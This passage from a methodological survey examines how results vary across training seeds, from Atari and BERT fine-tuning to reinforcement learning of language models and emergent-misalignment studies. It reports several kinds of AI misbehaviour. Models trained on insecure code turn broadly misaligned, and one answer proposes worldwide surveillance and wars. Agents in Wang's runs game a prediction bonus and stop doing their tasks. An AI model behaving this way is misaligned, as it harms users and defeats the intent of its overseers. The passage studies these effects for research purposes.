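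The stratified bootstrap estimates how much a score such as the interquartile mean would change with new runs. For each game, the program draws four scores at random from that game's four, with repeats allowed. One draw might give 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 for game A, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 for B and 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0 for C, with an interquartile mean of 0.52. The program repeats this, say, 10,000 times and sorts the results. The range from the 250th to the 9,750th is a 95% interval. "Stratified" means that the program draws within each game, so every resample has the same mix of games and the interval reflects only variation between runs.

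On the 26 Atari games, these intervals were reliable with about ten runs and too narrow with three. A small alignment experiment often has one task and three runs per arm, which allows only ten distinct resamples, too few to estimate an interval well. The interquartile mean also suits questions about typical performance better than questions about safety. If one run in eight learns to deceive the user, the interquartile mean leaves out the most important result because it trims the top quarter of runs.

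### What changes with a pretrained model

An Atari agent starts from random weights and has to find its first successes by chance. Agarwal and colleagues note that exploring with little data widens the spread between runs. But a language model can usually solve a fair share of its training problems from the start. If it solves a problem 30% of the time, a group of eight answers contains both successes and failures 94% of the time. Every seed therefore gets useful comparisons from the first batch, without having to wait for a lucky success.

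Another difference is the critic, a second model that predicts how well the agent will do from a given point. PPO relies on one, while GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), Shan, Zhong and colleagues trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict whether a partial solution to a mathematics problem would end in a correct answer. They used ten seeds at each size, and the error varied sharply between seeds at every size. Dropping the critic may therefore make runs more alike, but the experiment measured the critics' errors, not how much the final scores of full reinforcement learning runs vary.

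Published spreads for language models also tend to cover only the last stage of training. *WinDOM* (2026) trains small models to find the right place to click on a screen. Its three GRPO runs started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and the seed controlled only the choice of 8,000 prompts, their order, and the sampling of answers. Accuracy varied by at most 0.9 points on each of three tests. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) also reran one late training stage from a shared checkpoint, with accuracies from 67.2% to 69.2%, and warns that these figures leave out variation from earlier stages. Results might vary more if the whole training process were repeated.

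### Spreads measured in 2026

The repeated runs that used the most compute are in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that write programs for competition problems. The researchers compared three rewards that differed in strictness. A lenient reward used only tests with small inputs, so slow programs could pass, while the strictest used every test. They trained three seeds with each reward, at both 7 and 32 billion parameters. A single 32-billion-parameter run took about 44 hours on 256 GPUs, or some 11,000 GPU-hours, which helps explain why there were only three seeds per setting.

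In *SD-Search* (2026), Ma, Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. They retrained three methods with five seeds each, keeping all other settings the same. *QLPO* (2026) compares a method meant to shorten a model's reasoning with ordinary GRPO, using three seeds on two models.

In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to solve programming tasks through a computer terminal. Their three runs are nearly the same, but they differ in the training step at which the team saved the model and, in one case, in the learning rate, so the spread in their results mixes seed variation with small changes to the recipe.

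*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) tests a variant of GRPO that gives more credit to rare correct solutions, using AIME competition problems. It reports pass@k, the share of problems where at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

The most erratic results are in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026). Wang trained agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and added a second training objective of predicting what the agent would see next. With an 8-billion-parameter model and this objective at full weight, two of three seeds collapsed and didn't recover. The third had the best result of any run in the study that used the prediction objective.

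| Study | Model size and task | Runs | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 32 billion, programming | 3 per reward | up to 0.5 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | 7 billion, programming | 3 per reward | about 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *QLPO* (GRPO arm) | 7 billion, average of five benchmarks | 3 | 0.5 |
| *QLPO* (GRPO arm) | 3 billion, average of five benchmarks | 3 | 0.7 |
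| Ma and colleagues | 3 billion, average of seven question sets | 5 | 0.8 |
| Raoof and colleagues | 8 billion, terminal tasks similar to training | 3 near-repeats | 0.8 |
| Raoof and colleagues | 8 billion, other agent tasks | 3 near-repeats | 1.0 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (GRPO arm) | 7 billion, AIME, pass@1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (GRPO arm) | 7 billion, AIME, pass@256 | 3 | 2.3 |
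| Wang | 8 billion, household tasks with added objective | 3 | two collapses, one success |

Most of these spreads are much smaller than the ±37% on HalfCheetah, but they can still mislead because the improvements that papers report are often small too. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, the new method scored 1.0 point higher than GRPO at pass@1 with the seed from the main experiment, but 0.1 and 0.5 points lower with the other two seeds. A paper that used only the main seed could have reported a pass@1 gain that probably isn't real. At pass@256, the method scored higher than GRPO with all three seeds. The main seed again gave the largest gain, 4.4 points, compared with 3.4 and 2.3 for the other two.

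Raoof and colleagues compared eight sources of training data with one run each. The best source averaged 21.7 over three benchmarks, the next 17.4, and the other six between 14.1 and 16.2. Three near-repeat runs on the best source scored 21.7, 21.2 and 19.7 on the same benchmarks. All three beat the runner-up, so the best source's first place looks reliable. Those three scores have a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so two single runs can differ by about 3 points by chance, which leaves the order of the other seven sources mostly uncertain.

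### Averages and their parts

The figures in the table that vary little between seeds are nearly all averages over many questions, and scores on subsets of those questions vary more. In the runs by Ma and colleagues, the two reinforcement learning methods had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.5 points on the six question sets with thousands of items, and 2.6 and 2.8 points on one with 125. Each question in that smaller set is worth 0.8 points, so 2.8 points is three or four questions.

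Part of that extra spread is sampling variance. Raoof and colleagues tested one finished model twice on every benchmark, and on most of them the two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points. On a finance benchmark with 50 tasks, they differed by about 11 points. The team concludes that most of the variation on individual benchmarks came from testing rather than training.

Sampling doesn't explain all of the variation between runs. If scores on the seven question sets in *SD-Search* varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, but the measured value is 0.8. This suggests that some runs were slightly better across the question sets, although five runs are too few to be sure.

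Other properties of a model can vary even when its accuracy barely changes. In *QLPO*, GRPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 or 0.7 points, but the length of its answers varied by about 12% of the average. At 32 billion parameters, Zheng and colleagues found almost the same pass rate under a lenient reward (61.7%) and the strictest one (61.6%), but the models failed in different ways. On hard problems, 17.3% of programs from the lenient arm were too slow or used too much memory, compared with 8.7% from the strict arm. Another 37.5% of programs from the lenient arm gave wrong answers or crashed, compared with 49.0% from the strict arm.

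These failure rates varied more between seeds than the pass rate did, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 3.3 points. This is probably partly because the hard problems are only a subset of the benchmark. The difference between the arms is still real, since it is several times the spread between seeds and also appears in the 7-billion-parameter models.

### Calm and noisy settings

A plausible explanation for why these results vary little between seeds is that the model succeeds often enough at the start for every seed to learn from similar comparisons. Wang's experiments show what can happen when it doesn't. In one set of runs, the agent earned a small bonus for correctly predicting its next observation. When every attempt in a group fails at the task, almost all the difference in their rewards comes from this bonus. Suppose four failed attempts earn bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. After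 GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16, as large as if the attempts had differed in task success. Making every bonus ten times smaller gives the same advantages.

The agents learned to make their surroundings predictable and stopped solving tasks. All eleven runs that kept this bonus under standard GRPO collapsed. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, performance returned to the level of training without the bonus.

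Every seed failed here, so a recipe can be unstable even when the outcome doesn't depend on the seed. The outcome depended on the seed only when the prediction task was a separate objective and the model had 8 billion parameters. Wang calls this recipe bistable, meaning that a run settles into one of two outcomes, but three runs are weak evidence for that. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the same objective caused no collapse, but two seeds still ended at different success rates, 68.6% and 57.9%.

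The stopping point also matters. In the main run by Raoof and colleagues, the average training reward rose from 0.47 to 0.51, then fell to 0.14 as the agent ran out of time more often. The team says its saved models come from before this collapse, so the spread of about 1 point does not reflect performance after a collapse. Runs with different seeds may well differ more in when they collapse than in how well they perform beforehand.

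It is less clear that reinforcement learning itself makes language model training noisy. Ma and colleagues also retrained a method that uses supervised fine-tuning, and its standard deviation was 0.7 points, against 0.8 for the two reinforcement learning methods. They took this as evidence that supervised training is steadier, but five runs can't distinguish 0.7 from 0.8. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's supervised runs on Greek had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, larger than any numerical spread in the table. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI coding agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model, most standard deviations over three training seeds were between 1 and 3 points, but one reached 5.6 on mathematics and another 6.9 on code. The feedback loop does add variation, but when a model starts out competent, other sources can easily outweigh it.

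Runs can also collapse when the agent doesn't gather its own data. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) studies agents that learn with the help of a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond. Five of eight runs with identical code collapsed on one task, while none collapsed on another task with the same eight seeds. One seed collapsed on one type of GPU but did well on another. The validation loss, which measures prediction error on data held back from training, kept improving through the collapses, so it gave no warning.

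### Where the evidence is thin

None of these studies varied the starting success rate, the length of training or the size of the test while holding the rest fixed. The cases with low and high variance between seeds differ in all three, and also in model, task and algorithm. The figures from Zheng and colleagues suggest that larger models might vary less between seeds, but their two models also had different pretraining.

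As in the Greek experiment, three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.5 points measured from three runs is compatible with a true value from 0.3 to 3.1. For the 0.8 points that Ma and colleagues found with five runs, the range is 0.5 to 2.3. Three runs can also easily miss rare failures. If a recipe collapses in one run out of five, none of the three runs will collapse about half the time.

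The table probably also reflects a selection effect. Teams tend to repeat the configuration they have already chosen as their best, as *WinDOM* did, and they would not have chosen one that collapsed during development. Small alignment projects usually train a first attempt at a new reward or task, and those results may well vary more between seeds than the table suggests.

Benchmark accuracy may also be a poor guide to how much alignment measurements vary between seeds. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models along five paths, some of which included GRPO, and measured how much they agreed with Democratic political positions. The typical standard deviation over three seeds ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the training path.

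## Fine-tuned language models with equal test scores and different behavior

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights until the model does well on the training examples. Many different settings of the weights do about equally well on those examples but can give different answers to inputs unlike the training data. The seed partly determines which setting a run reaches. Two runs can therefore get the same score on a standard test, whose questions resemble the training examples, and still behave differently on other inputs.

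### A hundred models and a shortcut

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset of sentence pairs. The model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the small final layer and the order of the examples.

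A model can do well on MNLI by answering "implies" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. A model that has learned the relevant grammar will mostly give the same answers, so MNLI does little to distinguish it from a model that uses this shortcut. McCoy and colleagues therefore also used HANS, a diagnostic set that includes pairs on which the shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although both sentences contain the same words.

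| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, standard test | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| HANS, word overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| – subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| – misleading phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| – passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On the standard test, all the models scored within 1.2 points of each other, and two models typically gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut fails, they scored from 5% to 55%. Someone who trained only one model could have concluded that fine-tuned BERT almost never distinguishes the subject of a sentence from its object, or that it usually does.

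The runs behaved similarly on some kinds of input outside the training data. All 100 failed almost completely on passive sentences, and all did well when word overlap gave the right answer. Runs can differ on unfamiliar inputs, but something they share, such as the pretrained weights or a strong shortcut in the data, can still lead them all to the same answer.

McCoy and colleagues think the variation arises because training has many equally good solutions, and small chance differences determine which one a run finds. Later work described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) fits this account, since it found that the models that handled word overlap well and those that failed lie in separate low-loss regions. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding training examples that cover more kinds of sentence, which would rule out some of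 the solutions.

### 2,100 fine-tuning trials

MNLI scores were steady, but on smaller datasets even the standard test score can vary a lot. The 625 entailment runs described earlier were part of a larger experiment in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT 2,100 times on four tasks. The other three tasks were recognizing paraphrases, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and classifying film reviews as positive or negative. On every task, the researchers paired every seed for the final layer's starting weights with every seed for data order. The final layer holds only 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights.

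The two seeds contributed about equally on every task, and fixing either one removed little of the variation, as with entailment. For paraphrases, the standard deviation fell only from 6.1 points to 5.8 or 5.9. Over 80% of the variance came from the particular combination of the two seeds, so a seed that worked well with one data order could easily do badly with another. For film reviews, which had 67,000 training examples instead of a few thousand, the standard deviation was only 0.28 points.

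Dodge and colleagues also report that some seeds are better than others on average. They compared the best and worst seed of each kind on each task and found a significant difference in all eight comparisons. But they chose the best and worst after seeing the results. If 25 seeds were all equally good, comparing the extremes would typically give a p-value of about 0.008, and five of the eight reported values, from 0.003 to 0.033, are consistent with that. The other three are far lower. One set of starting weights ranked first on two tasks, second on the third and third on the last, which is unlikely to be luck. So some seeds probably are better than others, though this explains little of the variance.

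The best score rises with the number of trials, and it was still rising after hundreds of them. On the entailment task, the best of the 625 models reached 77.3%, while earlier papers had reported 70.0% and 70.4% for the same model. This gain of 7 points, or about 19 of the 277 validation questions, came entirely from trying more seeds. If a paper reports only its best seed, the score may therefore reflect how many seeds were tried.

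### Why some runs failed

Many of the low scores came from runs that learned nothing. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, count a run as failed if its final accuracy is no higher than it would be if the model always gave the most common answer. Researchers had blamed such failures on small datasets or on the model forgetting what it learned in pretraining.

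To test the first explanation, Mosbach and colleagues cut three datasets to 1,000 examples and trained 25 models on each. With the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed. When they trained on the small datasets for as many updates as on the full ones, failures disappeared on two datasets and fell to a single run on the third. The extra failures came from too few updates, since 1,000 examples in batches of 16 give only about 190 updates in three passes.

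Failed models lost some of their ability to predict words, mainly in the top layers. But their training loss stayed near 0.69 throughout, the loss from guessing between two answers, so they had learned nothing new that could have replaced their old knowledge. In a failed run, the gradients in the lower layers shrank almost to zero early in training and never recovered.

The main cause was that the standard BERT recipe left out a correction in the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam, the usual optimizer, keeps running averages of past gradients, which are unreliable at first. The original version of Adam compensates by multiplying the step size at update t by √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)/(1 − 0.9ᵗ), which is about 0.32 at the first update, 0.15 at the tenth and 0.80 at the thousandth. Without this correction, the recipe's early steps were several times too large.

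Mosbach and colleagues restored the correction and trained for 20 passes instead of three. On the grammar task, scored by a correlation from −100 to 100, the standard deviation over 25 seeds fell from 25.6 to 1.8 and the mean rose from 45.6 to 62.1. On the paraphrase task, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 0.8. A large spread between seeds can thus come from a fault in the training recipe, and fixing it may take less compute than averaging over more runs.

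On the entailment task, the standard deviation was still 2.7 points even among runs with nearly the same, very low training loss. Mosbach and colleagues attribute this remaining variation to differences in how well the models generalize.

### Differences that come from a finite test

Some of those remaining differences may be specific to the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 60,000 times with different seeds. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. The quarter of runs that scored highest on the first half did only 0.02 points better than the average of all runs on the second half, so choosing a seed by its test score would have gained almost nothing on new images.

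Two classifiers can make mistakes on different images and still be equally accurate over an unlimited supply of them. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If a mistake on one image says nothing about a run's chance of a mistake on another, then

variance of test accuracy = (1/n²) × the sum of εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) over all n images

For CIFAR-10 this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The small excess reflects real differences in quality, which have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points (the square root of the difference between the two squared values). The noise is separate from the sampling variance discussed earlier, since each classifier always gives the same answer to the same image.

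For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan shows that the standard deviation due to the test's finite size is about √(error rate / 2n), where n is the number of test questions. The improved entailment recipe of Mosbach and colleagues had an error rate of 32.7% on 278 questions, which gives 2.4 points. Most of the 2.7 points that they attribute to generalization could therefore come from the small test. The formula probably gives too high a figure here, because it relies on two runs disagreeing about as often as each is wrong. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights seem to disagree less often than that. On MNLI, McCoy's models were wrong 16% of the time but disagreed on only 6.9% of examples.

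Unstable training is an exception, as Jordan shows by fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on the paraphrase task. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test, but only an estimated 0.21 over unlimited similar questions. For the larger, less stable model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the variation came from real differences between runs.

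### Whether the argument holds outside the training data

Jordan's argument explains most of the spread that McCoy and colleagues saw on the standard test. If two models disagree on 6.9% of 9,815 examples and their errors are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy is at most 0.19 points. The best and worst of 100 such models would typically be about 0.9 points apart, and the actual gap was 1.2 points.

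On the HANS sentence pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, the models' mean score was 28%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Independent errors could produce a standard deviation that large only if the test had about 14 pairs (0.28 × 0.72 / 0.12²), and this part of HANS has thousands. The spread therefore reflects real differences in how the models handled these sentences.

Jordan found a smaller version of the same contrast among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The real standard deviation in accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on the usual test and 0.071 on a newer test built to resemble it. It was between 0.179 and 0.257 on three sets of unusual images, and highest for sketches. Runs that did well on sketches were no better than others on a set of household objects in odd positions. A seed that does well on one kind of unfamiliar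 input may therefore be no better than average on another.

Jordan doesn't know why variance increases on unfamiliar inputs, but cites a theoretical analysis of simple classifiers that offers a reason. If a feature never occurs in training, the model can't learn how to weigh it, so the random starting weights still influence the answer when that feature appears in a test input. The analysis covers models without pretraining. Pretraining should reduce this effect because every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights, but McCoy's models shared all their pretrained weights and still diverged widely.

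A larger spread on unfamiliar inputs isn't always evidence of real differences between runs, because a small test set can also produce it. In *AMU-EURANOVA at CASE 2021 Task 1*, Bouscarrat, Bonnefoy and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a multilingual BERT to find details of protests in news reports. They had 808 passages in English, 33 in Spanish and 30 in Portuguese, and ran each version of their recipe 20 times. The standard deviation was 0.5 to 0.9 points in English and 2.8 to 3.9 in Spanish. They tested on a fifth of the passages, which is about 160 in English and seven in Spanish. That difference in test size would make the Spanish spread nearly five times as large, enough to account for the whole gap, so the results don't show that the scarce Spanish data left the model's behavior in Spanish undetermined.

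Jordan's split-half check would also help with alignment measurements. A team with several runs can randomly split its test questions in half and see whether the runs that give the most misaligned answers on one half also do so on the other. If so, the runs differ in a general tendency. Otherwise, the differences may be limited to particular questions and would probably shrink if the team tested on more questions.

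### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

All the BERT runs described so far started from one pretrained model. McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining would make the results vary even more. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and released all 25 models, which made it possible to study this. Each pretraining run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's AI chips, so few fine-tuning projects had the computing power to do the same.

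As a demonstration, they measured gender bias in a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to, training it five times on top of each pretrained model. The bias score is the correlation between the system's tendency to link a job with male or female pronouns and the actual share of men and women in that job. Accuracy was similar for every pretraining seed, at 62.6 ± 1.2%, but the bias correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that variation came from training the pronoun system, and a large part came from the pretraining seed.

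The researchers then continued pretraining each model on text with the gendered pronouns randomly swapped, and the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. Because they compared each model with its own earlier version, the effect was clear despite the wide range across models (p = 0.001). Comparing one treated model with a different untreated one might well have shown no drop, or even a rise.

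Sellam and colleagues also tested whether it helps to use the swapped text from the start of pretraining. The correlation fell by a further 0.06. The p-value for this drop was 0.005 when they allowed only for the choice of seeds, 0.053 when they allowed only for the choice of the 60 jobs in the test, and 0.132 when they allowed for both. A calculation that leaves out either source of uncertainty will overstate the evidence for an effect.

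Fine-tuning one released model with five seeds does not measure variation from pretraining, which is another reason claims about language models in general require tests on several base models.

### Evidence from newer and larger models

BERT is an encoder, which reads a whole text and fills in missing words or assigns the text a label. Today's chatbots are decoders, which generate text. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released ten pretraining runs for each of five sizes of decoder, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but models of the same size trained with different seeds often chose different answers. Their agreement settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. At that level, two models would choose the same answer about 62% of the time on a question with four equally popular options.

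Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were outliers, with sudden jumps in training loss and low final accuracy, while none of the forty runs at smaller sizes were. Larger models are therefore not necessarily more stable, and the larger BERT was also less stable than the smaller one. Other properties hardly depend on the seed. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, used some of these runs to estimate which training texts move a model toward its final weights. Literary texts mattered more early in training and scientific texts mattered more later, a pattern that was broadly the same across seeds.

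The PolyPythias runs also varied a lot on tests of gender bias, which resembles the MultiBERTs result. But van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are unreliable because they are small or include poor questions, so different scores between seeds may not mean that the models differ in bias.

There is much less evidence on fine-tuned decoders with billions of parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues mention another team's ten pretraining runs of a 7-billion-parameter model, but those models are not public. Some of the repeated runs described in earlier sections fit the pattern. Among the GRPO runs in *QLPO*, answer length varied much more than accuracy, presumably because the reward depended on correctness and not on length. The models that Fraser and colleagues trained only on harmless instructions differed between seeds in how often they fulfilled harmful requests. The Greek models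 of Kirouane and Petrocheilos are a counterexample, since their accuracy varied widely while the length and language of their reasoning stayed nearly the same. All of these experiments had far fewer than 100 runs, so they can't show the full range of outcomes as McCoy's did.

The training recipe also affects how much a model's random starting weights influence its final behavior. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers from random starting weights and varied how large those weights were. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate (the size of each update), every version got more than 99.5% of the training images right, but test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with small starting weights to 58.6% with large ones. Training for 5,000 passes instead of 300 made almost no difference. The gap shrank from 26.5 points to 4.3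 with Adam, and disappeared with a well-tuned version of gradient descent.

This experiment deliberately changed the scale of the starting weights, which a new seed doesn't do, and it used no pretrained model, so its figures don't predict the spread between fine-tuning seeds. It does show that models that fit the training data almost perfectly can still differ greatly, and that the choice of optimizer can remove those differences. McCoy's runs varied on HANS even though the BERT recipe uses a version of Adam, so a good optimizer doesn't guarantee consistent behavior on unfamiliar inputs.

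### Why alignment measurements are exposed

HANS differs from MNLI mainly in the kinds of sentences it contains. The task is nearly the same, except that HANS combines "contradicts" and "neither" into a single answer. Alignment experiments often test behavior much further from the training data. In a typical study of emergent misalignment, every training example is a request for code followed by insecure code, and researchers then ask the model what it would do as ruler of the world. The training loss does not depend on the model's answer to that question. The answer depends on pretraining and on side effects of the weight updates, which can differ from run to run.

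Two runs may have the same loss curve and produce models that write insecure code equally often but differ in how misaligned they are. Researchers can detect this difference only by measuring misalignment itself in several runs.

McCoy and colleagues propose adding training examples that determine the model's behavior in cases the original data leaves open. This is reasonable for a developer who wants dependable behavior and could, for example, include ordinary conversations with harmless answers alongside the code. The approach is less useful to a researcher who wants to know what training on insecure code does by itself, because the added examples would change the behavior under study.

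## How misalignment results vary across repeated training runs

Emergent misalignment is the broadly harmful behavior that can follow training on a narrow task. *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, by the researchers who discovered it, warns that models fine-tuned identically except for the seed differ in how misaligned they become, so it recommends training at least a couple of models per setup. It also warns that a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers only some of the time, and that tiny changes to the test questions can greatly change how often it does.

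A single answer can be misleading about how a model usually behaves. One reader's model produced an answer proposing worldwide surveillance and several wars, but when the reader sampled 1,000 more answers to the same prompt, none was misaligned in that way.

Several teams have since trained two or more models per setup. Their results support the warning about seeds, but some apparent disagreements between seeds are weaker evidence than they look.

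### Twelve models with two seeds

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned twelve open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. Any fine-tuning can weaken a model's alignment a little, so for each seed they trained one copy of the model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. A judge model scored each copy's 720 completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned.

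The table gives the secure copy's average score minus the insecure copy's, so a positive gap means that insecure code made the model more misaligned.

| Model | Parameters | Gap with seed 100 | Gap with seed 200 | Emergent misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | Consistent |
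| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | Inconsistent |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | Inconsistent |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | +0.22 (p = 0.287) | +0.18 (p = 0.387) | No |
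| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | +0.29 (p = 0.289) | +0.24 (p = 0.376) | No |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 (p = 0.274) | +0.28 (p = 0.265) | No |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | +0.11 (p = 0.732) | +0.35 (p = 0.299) | No |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 (p = 0.151) | −0.48 (p = 0.653) | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | +0.07 (p = 0.853) | No data | Not classified |

Schreiber and Goldstein call misalignment consistent when the gap is significant with both seeds, and inconsistent when it is significant with only one. By this rule, 2 of the 12 models showed consistent emergent misalignment and 3 showed inconsistent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect is far from universal.

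### "Significant on one seed only"

Each p-value in the table comes from comparing the completions of one insecure model with those of one secure model, so it accounts for sampling variance but not for variance between training runs.

It is a mistake to conclude that two seeds differ just because one gave a significant result and the other didn't. Take Llama-3.1-70B, with gaps of 0.99 and 2.06. A p-value of 0.051 means that the first gap is 1.95 standard errors from zero, so its standard error is 0.99/1.95, or about 0.51. If the second gap is equally noisy, then

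standard error of the difference = √(0.51² + 0.51²) ≈ 0.72

The two gaps differ by 1.07, which is 1.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.14). Two runs with the same underlying gap could easily differ by this much.

Even if seeds made no difference, it would be common for exactly one of the two tests to reach significance. If every pair of Llama-3.1-70B runs had a true gap of 1.53, the average of the two measured gaps, each test would have about an 85% chance of reaching significance, so exactly one of the two would do so about a quarter of the time. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, whose scores are noisier, this would happen about half the time.

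The labels also don't reflect the size of the effect. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Llama-3.1-70B are labeled "inconsistent" despite average gaps of 1.82 and 1.53, while Qwen3-235B, with an average gap of 1.12, is labeled "consistent" because its scores are less noisy.

The seeds disagree most clearly for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model labeled "No", which came out slightly more misaligned than its secure copy with one seed and slightly less with the other. The two gaps differ by 0.70 with a standard error of about 0.25, which gives a p-value of 0.005. The same calculation is possible for nine of the models, assuming equal noise in both seeds where the table gives only one exact p-value. If there were no real differences between seeds, the chance of at least one result this extreme among nine comparisons would be about 4%, so the evidence for a real difference is reasonable but not overwhelming.

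These calculations probably overstate the noise. Every model completed the same 240 sentences, so a sentence that tends to produce bad completions lowers every model's score, but the tests treat that shared effect as random error. The difference between the two Llama-3.1-70B seeds may therefore be real, although the published p-values can't establish it.

### Treating each seed as one observation

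To test a claim about the recipe, we can treat each gap as a single observation. Each model then has only two observations, so the intervals are very wide. DeepSeek-V3.1 has by far the largest effect, with an average gap of 3.74, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.9 to 12.4.

We can estimate the variation in the gaps better by assuming it is the same for every model and using all eleven pairs. The standard deviation is then about 0.53 points, and an average of two gaps has a margin of error of roughly ±0.8. Four models have averages above that margin: DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-235B. GPT-OSS-20B also exceeds it, but in the opposite direction, with an average of −0.97. That result is probably an artifact, because its scores are much noisier than most, so the assumption of equal variation fails for it. Still, "four of eleven" is at least as good a summary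 of the table as "two of twelve".

A study can also spread its runs over many setups instead of repeating each one. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) trained eight open models on thirteen datasets, with one run for each of the 104 combinations. The paper acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates cover the test data but not the variation between runs. This gap matters most for claims about a single combination. The finding that deception tends to increase across models is less affected by this gap, because each model contributes thirteen runs and unusual ones partly cancel out.

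The two studies disagree about whether misalignment increases with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it does, with a correlation of 0.67 across the twelve open models and GPT-4o, while *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship. Variation between seeds could explain the disagreement, but so could other factors. As Schreiber and Goldstein point out, their correlation depends on models with more than 200 billion parameters. The two largest effects may also account for it.

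*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports that training a model to answer in a particular style also made it give more stereotyped answers, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points with three seeds. Only the first increase was significant on its own, but all three were in the same direction. The paper therefore gives the effect as a range of 0.57 to 1.24 points, which is better than calling it inconsistent. Retesting one of the models changed its score by only 0.013 points, so repeating the test would not have shown how much the result varied between training runs.

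### When misalignment appears

Schreiber and Goldstein also saved each model every few steps, to see whether stopping early could prevent misalignment. They looked for the last checkpoint at which the insecure copy was not significantly worse than the secure one. By then, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-coding task on average, so the researchers recommend early stopping.

The last safe point to stop training can depend on the seed. For DeepSeek-V3.1, it was step 8 of 40 with both seeds. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the task, and step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%. A developer who tried only the first seed and stopped every later run at step 24 could have ended up with a misaligned model.

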